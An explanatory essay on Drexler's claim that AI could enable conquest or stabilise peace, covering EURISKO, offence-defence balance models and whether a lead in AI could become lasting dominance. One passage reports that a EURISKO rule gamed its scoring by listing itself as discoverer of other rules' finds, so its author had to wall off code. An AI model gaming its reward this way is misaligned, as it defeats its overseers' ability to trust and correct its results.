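# AI as a Tool for Building Tools: Whether It Could Stabilise Peace or Enable Conquest

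## The argument and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing a program or designing an engine. Like electricity, it is a general-purpose technology that improves work in many fields and prompts further inventions in them. It is dual-use in the usual sense, with many civilian and military uses, and also in a narrower sense often used in arguments about war, which is the one that matters here: one army can use it to attack and another can use it to defend itself. If such a technology improves quickly, it could unsettle relations between states, and the first state to master it might be able to dominate the rest.

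The American engineer K. Eric Drexler put forward an early version of this worry in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book introduced a wide public to nanotechnology, and above all to the molecular assembler, a machine too small to see that would build objects by putting molecules in place under computer control. The argument appears in a section of Chapter 5 called "The AI Race", after the book turns from assemblers to thinking machines.

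### The passage and its premises

It takes up only a few sentences. AI, Drexler wrote, is "the ultimate tool because it will help us build all possible tools". Aggressors "could use them for conquest", while foresighted defenders could use the same systems "to stabilize peace". He thought AI might even help people to control AI. Then comes an old proverb in a new form: "The hand that rocks the AI cradle may well rule the world." From all this he concluded that people need foresight and a careful strategy. With one premise from elsewhere in the book, the third below, the reasoning runs:

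1. AI speeds up the making of every tool, and better AI is one of those tools.
2. The same ability serves an aggressor and a defender.
3. A party far enough ahead in AI could gain military superiority suddenly, before anyone else can respond.
4. Therefore people must settle their strategy before any party has such a lead.

The conclusion is weaker than the proverb. Getting from premise 3 to ruling the world requires the further assumption that military superiority secures lasting obedience, and the passage does not argue for it. Drexler comes closer to doing so in his chapters on danger and strategy, where he calls the party that first achieves a decisive technology the "leading force". The fourth line does not need the assumption about obedience, because if there is even a fair chance that premise 3 is true, a strategy that starts after the breakthrough starts too late, whether or not the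 winner goes on to rule anyone.

Premises 2 and 3 also fit together less well than the passage suggests. Premise 2 is about what people can do with AI, while premise 3 is about one party having much more of it than the others. If two rivals have equally good AI, premise 3 doesn't apply, even though premise 2 still applies in full.

In 1986, the familiar way for defenders to stabilise peace was deterrence, in which a state refrains from attacking because it expects to lose more from retaliation than it could gain from the attack. Drexler hoped to go beyond deterrence with what he called active shields, defences that stop an attack without threatening anyone.

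### Automated engineering and design-ahead

Premise 1 rests on what Drexler called automated engineering. Computers take over more and more of the designer's work until a person need only give a broad specification and the machine returns a detailed design. He distinguished this "technical AI" from "social AI", which deals with human minds and might hold a conversation, and he thought technical AI could transform the world without social AI. The argument therefore requires only a machine that designs well and fast, whether or not it resembles a person.

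His second idea, design-ahead, means using known physical principles to design devices that nobody yet has the tools to build. Such designs can't help win a war until someone builds the devices, but engineers with AI could accumulate designs for assembler-made products years before the first assembler works. Once it worked, its owner would start building at once, and faster computers would be among the first products. Those computers would speed up the next round of design.

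Drexler supposed that assemblers could build hardware about a million times as fast as the brain, and estimated that a machine with such hardware could do an engineer-year of design every ten seconds. The arithmetic holds up, since a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.2 million seconds, which a million-fold speed-up reduces to about seven seconds. At Drexler's rate, a single machine would do 8,640 engineer-years of design in a day. If fabrication is nearly as fast, premise 3 follows quite naturally. Drexler wrote in a later chapter that a state with the first assemblers could create a decisive force "if not literally overnight, then at least with unprecedented speed".

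The weak point is the assumption that designs made before the tools to build them will work when those tools arrive. Engineers ordinarily spend much of their time finding out that their designs don't work. Drexler's answer, developed at length in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), was to stay within well-understood physics and leave wide margins. A committee of the US National Research Council later examined that analysis. In a letter to readers in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) reports that the committee found that quantities such as error rates and speed of operation "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and that it called for experiments. He took this as vindication after years of official scorn. The verdict is mixed for design-ahead, because building an arsenal directly from untested designs would require the confidence that the committee did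 not find.

### EURISKO

Drexler had a working example of automated design. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had written EURISKO, a program that learned by discovery, and in 1981 he entered it in the American championship of Traveller, a war game of futuristic naval fleets. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Each ship involved about fifty choices with roughly ten options apiece, which makes about 10^50 possible designs for one ship, far too many to try in turn.

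Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) explains how the program searched. Lenat gave it the game's rules as 146 concepts, such as "weapon" and "agility", and a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO altered the fleet and simulated a battle between the old version and the new. It then compared winner and loser, framed several general rules that would have favoured the winner, and checked them against earlier battles. The rules that survived this check narrowed the next round of alterations. The search took 1,300 hours of computing and, by Johnson's count, some 10,000 battles. Every morning Lenat read the night's results, deleted rules he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked.

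The resulting fleet looked absurd to experienced players. It had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons and hardly any large ones. In a typical battle, the enemy's fleet of twenty giant ships sank about fifteen of EURISKO's in the first exchange and lost five of its own. By the time the enemy was down to one ship, EURISKO still had 46. Most opponents resigned early. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the best designs illegal or useless. EURISKO's more general rules of thumb still applied, and it won again with a fleet of very fast ships that had no armour.

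Lenat credited himself with about 60 per cent of the win and EURISKO with 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone. In his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognised the worth of some it had undervalued and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of its time. That division of work fits the early stage of automated engineering reasonably well. However, the 1981 runner-up had a similar but less extreme fleet, so EURISKO's lead was smaller than the string of resignations suggests.

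Lenat also acknowledged that most of the program's discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100 aboard, still enough to run the ship. Lenat wrote that little of this had any bearing on real naval design. His point can be taken further. EURISKO could design ships before the battle with complete success because its simulator and the battle used the same rulebook. A real navy has no such rulebook, so its designs can fail wherever the simulation differs from conditions at sea.

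Lenat also tried the program on physical engineering. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reports that it produced some novel designs and design rules for three-dimensional microelectronic devices. This is better evidence for premise 1 than the war game, but a human expert guided the program here too. Gibbons, who knew the physics, soon decided that the program was working at too low a level of detail, and the team moved it to a higher one.

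The record from those years gives little support to the second half of premise 1, that AI helps to build better AI. Lenat had hoped that EURISKO would improve the code that controlled it, but he reports that its attempts always ended in bugs. Its changes to other parts of its own program occasionally helped, but most were useless or harmful. Outsiders could check little of this for four decades because Lenat kept the code to himself. After his death, White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files had turned up in a public archive of Stanford's old computers, and another enthusiast soon had the program running again with almost no changes. EURISKO's failure to improve itself is weak evidence about present systems, and laboratories now measure directly how well those systems do AI research.

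### What is left without assemblers

Drexler tied his argument to assemblers, which nobody has built. In his 2006 letter he still placed them in the future, but he had changed the design. He now considered tiny self-copying machines needlessly complex and proposed desktop factories instead, in which ten kilograms of machinery would make ten kilograms of products in hours or less, though nobody has built one of these either.

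Drexler's record as a forecaster is uneven. In 1986 he expected a worldwide hypertext system within about a decade, when hardly anyone else did, and the World Wide Web then appeared. In 1995 he expected complete assemblers, the revival of people frozen after death and the copying of minds into computers by 2026, and none of these has happened. In 2006 he wrote that revolutionary advances in AI were still waiting for new ideas. The blog post *My Critique Of Drexler* praises *Nanosystems* as a book in which little is likely to be very wrong, but criticises him where he goes well beyond physical science, as he does in the claim about ruling the world. That claim has no date, so his missed dates don't refute it, but they are a reason to check each premise separately rather than accept any of them on his authority.

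Premise 1 partly holds even without an assembler, because AI can still speed up design. For most physical goods, though, design is only one stage, and testing, tooling and production still take time. Software is the exception because the finished design is the product, so a program that breaks into an enemy's network needs no factory. Better AI falls somewhere in between. A new training method is software, but using it requires compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems, and compute comes from chip plants, data centres and power stations that take years to build.

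Premise 2 loses nothing, since it never depended on how people make things.

This weakens premise 3, which relied on combining fast design with fast fabrication to make superiority sudden. Only fast design exists. A state whose AI designs a superior submarine in an afternoon must still build it, and in the meantime its rivals can watch, copy, protest or arm. A state might still gain sudden superiority through things that are themselves software, or through new software for weapons it already has. That may be enough to matter, but it is much less than Drexler described, and anyone who repeats his conclusion today has to explain the speed some other way. The fourth line, the call to settle strategy early, depends on whatever remains of the third.

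### Three claims, and Putin's version of one of them

People who cite the argument tend to treat three claims as one: that AI builds tools, that it helps both attackers and defenders, and that whoever controls it will rule. Each needs its own evidence. Tests of what AI can design or discover provide evidence for or against the first. Judging the second requires comparing what attackers and defenders each gain from the same system. The third depends on whether a single party can control AI at all, whether that party's lead would last, and whether other states would have to yield to it.

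EURISKO shows how much these claims differ. Its victories support the claim about tools, but they don't show what happens when both sides have such a program, because only one side did. As for ruling, this was only a game, but winning did not put Lenat in charge of it. By his account to Johnson, the organisers told him they would discontinue the tournament if he entered and won a third time, and he stayed away. He also lacked full control of the program, whereas the proverb about the cradle assumes that the child obeys. One rule that EURISKO invented earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of other rules' best finds, and Lenat had to wall off part of the code to stop that sort of thing.

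The best-known statement of the third claim comes from Russian president Vladimir Putin, who told schoolchildren on 1 September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, points out that some outlets misreported this as a threat of Russian conquest. Putin also said that "it would be strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", and promised that if Russia came to lead, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as he said it did with nuclear technology. He predicted that countries would fight their future wars with drones. Unlike Drexler, Putin did not qualify the claim with "may well" or explain how the leader would come to rule.

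Putin's warning against a monopoly gets much less attention than the line before it, but it changes the meaning of his remarks. He did not speak as if he were sure of winning. According to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), a transcript of his opening remarks that day, he told the same audience that some countries had far larger populations than Russia and others had much more effective technology, and that Russia needed new advances to keep its sovereignty. At a later AI conference in Moscow, covered by the news agency AP, he called the dominance of foreign AI in Russia unacceptable and dangerous, and complained that systems trained on Western data carry Western norms. So he feared depending on someone else's frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), which can happen to a state without a war and without anyone ruling the world.

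## Whether a tool open to both sides helps the attacker or the defender

Drexler's second premise, that the same AI serves both aggressor and defender, leaves open which gains more from it. If attackers gain more, AI makes conquest easier even when every state has it, but if defenders do, its spread helps keep the peace even if nobody planned it. Political scientists call this the offence–defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending against the attack. They developed the idea for armies, fleets and missiles, and writers on AI have borrowed it.

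### Jervis's four situations

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, is the usual starting point for this question. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Bars on a house's windows threaten only burglars, but states can rarely protect themselves without threatening others. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy threatened every country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Britain also objected to Germany's new fleet. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain closer to Berlin.

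Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. This can mean that a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, which drives arms races. It can also mean that the side that strikes first gains an advantage, which can turn a crisis into a war. The second variable is whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also equip it to attack. If they don't, a state can arm itself without frightening its neighbours, and a state that buys attacking weapons reveals its aggressive intentions.

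| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": arms races, and good reasons to strike first. Nearest case: Europe before 1914 | A milder security dilemma, because new arms protect their owner more than they threaten others. Nearest case: most of history |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed, though usually with some warning. Hypothetical case: missile submarines that an enemy can easily hunt down | "Doubly stable": peaceful states have no reason to buy attacking weapons |

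Jervis called the top left the worst for states that are content with what they have and the bottom right the safest, with the other two in between. His example of the safest is also Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century, as it would have been if its leaders had understood their own weapons. They remembered Bismarck's short, easy victories and expected whoever moved first to win, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. States act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, so a widely shared mistake about AI could be dangerous whichever side AI actually favours.

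In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe dispute the ordering. In their model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. A strong defensive advantage is still best, but a moderate offensive advantage is worse than a strong one. When the offensive advantage is strong, war is likely but tends to be small and quick. When it is moderate, states pay for heavy arms to deter each other and fight large wars if deterrence fails. If the model is right, a technology that shifts the balance partly towards offence could do more harm than one that shifts it fully.

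### Where AI belongs among them

Jervis's second variable is whether offence can be told apart from defence, and with AI this is hard to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that find software flaws, which help defenders fix the flaws and attackers exploit them. An inspector can count tanks, but can tell little about what the models in a data centre are for by looking at the building from outside. According to *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), which applies Jervis's idea to large general-purpose models, outsiders have to tell civilian work from military work before they can ask whether the military work is offensive, and at some stages of development the distinction between offence and defence doesn't apply at all.

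That puts AI in the upper row of the table, at least for now. Its column is harder to determine. The 2026 safety report cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. For computer security, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an earlier update in the same series, calls the future balance unclear. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also calls the overall balance between AI's harmful and protective uses unclear.

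Drexler has since used Jervis's scheme to argue, in the essay *Coercive Cooperation*, that advanced AI could move states from the most dangerous situation towards the most stable one. It could design defences that threaten nobody and help states verify that they are purely defensive. He is describing what governments could do with systems far more capable than today's, so his hope and the gloomier assessments of present AI could both be correct.

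Much of the disagreement comes from treating AI as one weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that a balance between offence and defence exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. AI could favour the attacker in germ warfare and the defender in a land war, so it cannot be given a single place in the table.

Some scholars doubt that the table is much use for any technology. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) questions whether there is a meaningful balance between offence and defence. He notes that offensive realists, who see states as driven to seek power over one another, think it hopeless to read a state's intentions from its weapons, because an aggressor has every reason to hide its intentions. Jervis conceded that in many cases nobody can say whether a weapon is offensive or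 defensive, and he quoted the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who thought it depended on "which end of it you are looking at".

### What happens when both sides grow

If AI helps to build every tool, it may mainly give both sides more of what they already have. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that in some kinds of conflict, equal growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

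In their model of a land invasion, a front might have ten points where an attacker could break through, with one unit defined as the largest force that can usefully fight at any one of them. The defender spreads its army evenly because it doesn't know where the attack will come. The attacker concentrates its army and loses twice as many troops as it faces at each point it attacks.

When both armies grow equally, the attacker gains at first because it has more troops to send through gaps in the defence, but further growth lets the defender fill those gaps. If the defender spreads its troops evenly over ten points, and the attacker has room for only one unit at each, the effect can be worked out. With one unit each, the attacker sends everything to one point, meets a tenth of a unit and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, it attacks at two points and gets 1.2 through. With four each, the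 figure falls back to 0.8, and with five it is zero, because the defender then has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit the attacker can bring there.

The Second World War offers some support for the idea that larger investments by both sides can favour the defender. France did not extend its fortifications, the Maginot Line, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through Belgium. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much. In 1944, a long Allied deception campaign kept German troops spread across many possible landing sites. A larger German army could have defended all of them more easily, even against a larger invasion.

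The pattern holds only if a defender at full strength at one point can stop an attack there, and if a defender can be at full strength everywhere. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and too many of them would get in each other's way. Suppose each interceptor stops its missile four times in five, and every missile that gets past hits the target. With one interceptor per missile, two missiles out of ten get through, or 200 out of 1,000, so the attacker gains whenever both sides add the same number. Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure that drone swarms fail the second condition. Drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so a defender might conceivably fill the air around a target.

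### An illustration with 100 flaws

AI can multiply effort most directly in software, where an attacker wants flaws that the defender has not yet found. In a hypothetical illustration of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender independently find each flaw with the same probability *p*, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can exploit a flaw if it finds the flaw and the defender misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected number left to exploit is 100*p*(1 − *p*).

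| *p*, for both sides | Expected number of flaws left to exploit | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | about 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | about 0.1 | 10% |

If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each have an independent 0.1 chance of finding any one of them, the attacker will find an average of 9 that the defender has not fixed. An AI tool that doubles both sides' chances to 0.2 raises that average to 16, but one that doubles them from 0.45 to 0.9 lowers it from about 25 to 9. Who benefits from a better tool therefore depends on how good both sides already were. When both chances are 0.1, the defender's work achieves very little, because the attacker finds about ten flaws and the defender has fixed only about one of them. This fits the view of the security researcher Eric Rescorla,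 whom Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, that attackers have rarely rediscovered the flaws that defenders find.

The last column is less favourable to defenders. Where a single flaw is enough to do serious damage, an average of nine leaves the defender unprotected, and even at *p* = 0.99 the attacker will more likely than not have a flaw to use. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent requires a *p* of about 0.9999. Defence eventually gains the advantage in the model, but a defender who needs complete safety has to be almost perfect first.

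The model assumes that the two searches are independent. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If they find exactly the same ones, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. Rivals who rent the same frontier AI system might find many of the same flaws. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them all the time, and the 2025 update warns that AI coding assistants can too. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders find most of the flaws in their systems and do it faster than new ones appear.

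The model also leaves out time. It has a single round and every fix takes effect at once, so an attacker cannot win by moving first. In practice, someone has to write the fix, called a patch, and every user has to install it, which hospitals, for example, are often slow to do. According to the 2025 update, defenders in some cases now have only days to deal with a flaw once it becomes public.

If defenders in the illustration install only a fraction *q* of their fixes in time, the expected number left is 100*p*(1 − *qp*). With *q* at one half, the number rises steadily from 9.5 at *p* = 0.1 to 50 at *p* = 1. The later phase, in which growth helps the defender, occurs only if defenders install more than half of their fixes in time. Better AI for finding flaws can't make up for late patching, although AI that speeds up patching could.

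The two sides also will not always improve together. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the scaling argument to organisations with outdated security and stresses that scaling helps only defenders who invest. In the illustration, an attacker at 0.9 facing an organisation with neglected security at 0.1 would have 81 flaws to choose from.

### Simple attacks and prepared defences

The models do not account for how hard it is to design each side's equipment. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that offence is a worry because a dangerous device is simpler than the system that stops it. An attacker needs only one working design for a harmful self-copying machine, while the people building a shield have to stop every such design. The same is true of germs and, to some extent, of malicious software. The attacker also chooses the time and the target, and can often keep trying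 after many failures.

AI weakens this argument in one way, because a complicated defence takes mainly design effort, which AI can supply quickly. Suppose a weapon takes ten engineer-years to design and its countermeasure takes a thousand. That gap is enormous for human engineers, but at the speed Drexler imagined for a single machine, the weapon would take under two minutes to design and the countermeasure less than three hours. But testing and production still take time, and the defender has to install its system wherever an attack might come, so the attacker's simpler device may be ready first.

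However, defenders usually fight on home ground. Jervis quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie's observation that a defender generally fires from behind shelter while the attacker crosses open ground. An advancing army must also stretch its supply lines through unfamiliar country. By an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack.

Defenders of software also have a kind of home advantage, because they control the network and can search their own code for flaws before releasing it. An intruder usually has to take several steps, and the 2025 update points out that each one gives defenders a chance to detect the intrusion. If there were five steps, each with an independent one-in-five chance of discovery, about a third of intruders would get through unnoticed.

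Defenders can also benefit from using the same software. When thousands of organisations use one program, any of them can report a flaw, and the repair protects them all. Experiments give the defender's case some support. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that in contests between AI agents, attackers had no significant advantage when a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the service running.

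How much these advantages help depends on what the defender controls. They help considerably in defending a border or a well-run computer network, but much less against a germ that spreads from person to person, because the defender has to protect the whole population and do most of the preparation before anyone knows which germ it will be.

### The scale of deployment

In a later essay, *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler rejects the search for technologies that favour defence. He calls the concept misleading because it assumes that both sides deploy weapons on roughly the same scale. If AI makes very fast production possible, one side could deploy many times more weapons than the other, and whether a given weapon favours attack or defence would matter much less.

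The missile example supports his point. With one interceptor per missile, 20 out of 100 missiles hit. With three per missile, the expected number of hits falls below one, although the technology is the same and equal growth on both sides would have favoured the attacker. Jervis gives an older example, the naval agreements of 1922, in which Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. A battleship can attack or defend, but with those numbers and distances neither navy could easily attack the other's home waters.

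However, scale can help attackers as well as defenders, just as AI can, since an aggressor that builds faster can also have the larger deployment. Drexler proposes that states deploy defences together and check each other's compliance, so the defensive advantage in his scheme comes from an agreement as much as from a technology. Without that agreement, even a real shield can look like preparation for an attack. Jervis warned that a state that becomes invulnerable by being stronger than the rest can use its security to exploit them. In the nuclear case, he classed the defence of cities as mainly offensive, since it would let a state attack with less fear of retaliation. This is a serious difficulty for the active shields that Drexler proposed in 1986, because a shield that threatens nobody by itself can still make it safer for its owner to use other weapons.

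### Whether AI is neutral at all

In *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, Bächle and Bareis reject the view, assumed so far, that AI is a tool that takes on the purposes of whoever holds it. They accept that AI has benevolent uses in medicine, research and education, but argue that its design carries a particular potential for violence. One reason they give is universality, since a system built for many purposes, not all of them predictable, can easily be used in war. Another is autonomy, which lets an army divide killing into automated steps of identifying, tracking and engaging a target, none of which requires a person.

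The same two researchers give a fuller account in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, where they describe the software that selects military targets as almost indistinguishable from the software that recommends films or posts. According to reporting they cite, the Israeli army used a system in Gaza that scored people from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. The mathematics of ranking is much the same for targets as for films or posts.

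Universality doesn't support Bächle and Bareis's conclusion very well. A technology that moves easily between films and air strikes is what most people mean by dual-use, and one designed only for violence would have fewer peaceful uses than AI has. Their point about autonomy is stronger, because automation lets a government use force with fewer people who might hesitate or refuse, but it applies to defence as well. The American Phalanx gun, in service since the 1980s and one of the examples in their book, automatically shoots down incoming rockets and shells. It is plainly violent by design, and it protects the people behind it. If Bächle and Bareis are right about violence, it is harder to believe that civilian AI can be kept apart from war, but aggressors and defenders can still both use AI.

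*Forget the “killing machine”* (Kettemann and Efferenn, 2026), a reply to a magazine cover story about deadly AI, takes a rival view. It argues that machines act through the people who develop and deploy them, and that the danger lies in how a society organises their use. This is a useful corrective to talk of AI as a force of its own, but the choices people make when designing a system can also favour some uses over others. At an event described in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Battle Does Not Stay On the Field*, researchers argued that technologies developed without meaningful legal limits spread beyond where they began, because companies market and export them. A targeting system trained and tested without such limits will not become neutral when a more cautious government buys it.

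Drexler's premise requires only that both sides can use AI effectively, not that AI is neutral in this stronger sense. Both sides can use it effectively even if the available systems suit one of them better. Which side the systems suit depends partly on what people decide to build. A laboratory can work on finding flaws or on repairing them, and a government can pay for faster patching as well as for new ways into other countries' networks.

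## How a lead in AI might turn into rule over other states

If rivals have similar AI, the most important factor is whether it suits attack or defence. Drexler's third premise covers the case where one rival is far ahead. The usual name for that position, a decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a party as having this advantage when its lead in technology and other respects is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

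Bostrom distinguished between having a decisive strategic advantage and being willing to use it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the policy researcher Govind Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology and might plausibly decide to do so. A germ that kills 99 per cent of humanity could therefore be decisive for a terrorist group but useless to a democracy. His definition doesn't require a war. For example, if a treaty put all advanced AI into one international project and punished defectors harshly, the project's leaders would have a decisive advantage.

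Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a definition that also requires the party to be able to keep its position indefinitely. On the combined definition, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one party to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Military superiority is much less than this, but the two are easy to confuse. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who want their country to race for AI seldom use Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority" instead.

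### The steps from a lead to lasting rule

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, give the name "dominance doctrine" to the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive advantage. In their reconstruction, AI that does AI research makes a small lead reinforce itself. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons, neutralises its opponents cheaply and maintains its dominance from then on. Written out in full, the claim needs seven things to be true:

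1. One party has a lead in AI.
2. The lead holds or widens for long enough to be useful.
3. The leader turns it into weapons or wealth.
4. Rivals fail to copy, steal or sabotage the leader's AI.
5. The leader can prevent retaliation or make it bearable.
6. The leader chooses to use its advantage against other states.
7. The result lasts.

A chain of seven steps can easily fail even if every step is likely. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 48 per cent chance, and at 80 per cent per step it would have 21 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration. The true chances surely depend on the size of the lead, which is why so much of the argument is about it. A party decades ahead would find nearly every later step easier.

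### Leads of years and leads of months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, makes the best-known military case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, to give its owner billions of automated scientists and engineers that could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. By his account, the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, and it destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31 of its own. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

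The arithmetic behind this is reasonable if one accepts the speed-up. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. A three-month lead equals only two and a half years, and it would take an eighty-fold speed-up to make it equal 20.

Aschenbrenner argues separately that a lead of "mere months" might be enough. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI so quickly that a few months could separate systems of roughly human ability from vastly superior ones. The first superintelligent systems might then disable a rival's forces by hacking, before anyone has built a new weapon. Software attacks, at least, would then have the speed that Drexler had expected from assemblers. A lead of years would also bring robot factories and economic growth of tens of per cent a year, enough to produce millions of missile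 interceptors and billions of drones. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction there will be, but argues that the leader needs no "godlike" advances, because the technological gap in the 1991 Gulf War was quite ordinary and still settled the battle. However, that victory did not remove Iraq's government.

### What a lead in time is worth

People usually state leads in months. To see how much more the leader can do, one also has to know how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's capability divided by the rival's is

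2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

| Lead | Capability doubles every year | Doubles every three months | Doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.19 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |
| 24 months | 4 times | 256 times | about 17 million times |

The two longer leads mark the range that Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in over China, according to the news site HODL FM. If capability doubles every year, even the longest lead makes the leader only four times as capable. The figure of 17 million assumes 24 monthly doublings in a row, and progress might not continue at that pace for so long.

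The ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's grows only if the rival falls further behind in time or capability starts doubling faster. If the doubling time shrinks from a year to a month, a rival that stays three months behind drops from about 84% of the leader's capability to 12.5%. An intelligence explosion could therefore make a lead of only a few months dangerous. The rival would still catch up if the leader paused for three months.

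The ratio between two states' AI capabilities does not by itself decide a war, partly because nobody has a measure of AI capability that is proportional to fighting power. Fighting power also depends on processes that AI only partly speeds up. Suppose a new missile takes four years to design, two to test and two to put into production. Designing it eight times faster would cut the programme from eight years to four and a half, and even instant design would leave four years of testing and production.

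The leader also has to fight its rivals' existing forces. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* grants that an AI able to simulate a battle accurately could find the easiest route through prepared defences, but says this route "would still be far from free". The leader's army must also put its AI to use, and The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* warns that a three-month lead in models can vanish if the other side is better at using AI to speed up its operations.

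On the other hand, a small ratio can sometimes be enough. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), contrasts a world in which more resources bring gradual gains with one in which they bring abrupt gains. In one of its examples, a trap in a military campaign is visible only to a planner that looks at least seven moves ahead. A planner that sees eight moves ahead can set the trap, and an opponent that sees six will walk into it. If they saw only five and three moves ahead, the gap would be the same size, but neither could use the trap. The paper leaves open whether a country with ten times its adversary's compute would make scientific discoveries decisively faster, a question that matters more than the ratio itself.

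### Rivals who are only slightly behind

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the assumption that being first to AGI is enough to dominate other states. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Supporters of a race seem to assume that AI at some level will dominate all weaker AI. The paper suggests that AI at level 30, for example, might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A system that could overwhelm every army of today may be unable to overwhelm the armies that exist when it is built, because they will have better AI too.

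If each level is one doubling, a gap of 15 levels is a capability ratio of about 33,000. By the table's formula, the leader would have to be 15 years ahead if capability doubles yearly, nearly four years ahead if it doubles every three months, and 15 months ahead if it doubles monthly. Nobody knows whether 15 is the right number, and with a threshold like the one in the planning example, a single level might be enough.

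Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a large lead in AI may be hard to gain. Adding more compute and data seems to bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. A laggard can also train its own model on the leader's outputs, or steal the leader's model. On a scale of five security levels, where the highest keeps out the best-resourced state spies, they put AI companies at two or three. In 2024 Aschenbrenner called it "trivial" for China to infiltrate American laboratories. He concluded that the laboratories should greatly tighten their security, but his account implies that the leader can't keep its lead until they do. A state that fears domination might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

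Pimpale doubts that an intelligence explosion would happen fast enough to open a large gap before anyone could copy or steal much. He notes that when Bostrom and others worked out these ideas, they could imagine hand-written programs that improved themselves within hours or weeks. Today's models take a long time to train, and he expects them to need months or years to become strongly superintelligent, so several projects could be improving at once.

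Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rapid, careless development makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI. That would be a catastrophe for the rivals too, but it would not give the leader power over them. All seven steps assume that the AI obeys the leader. This objection is weaker if the leader is far enough ahead to slow down and take precautions.

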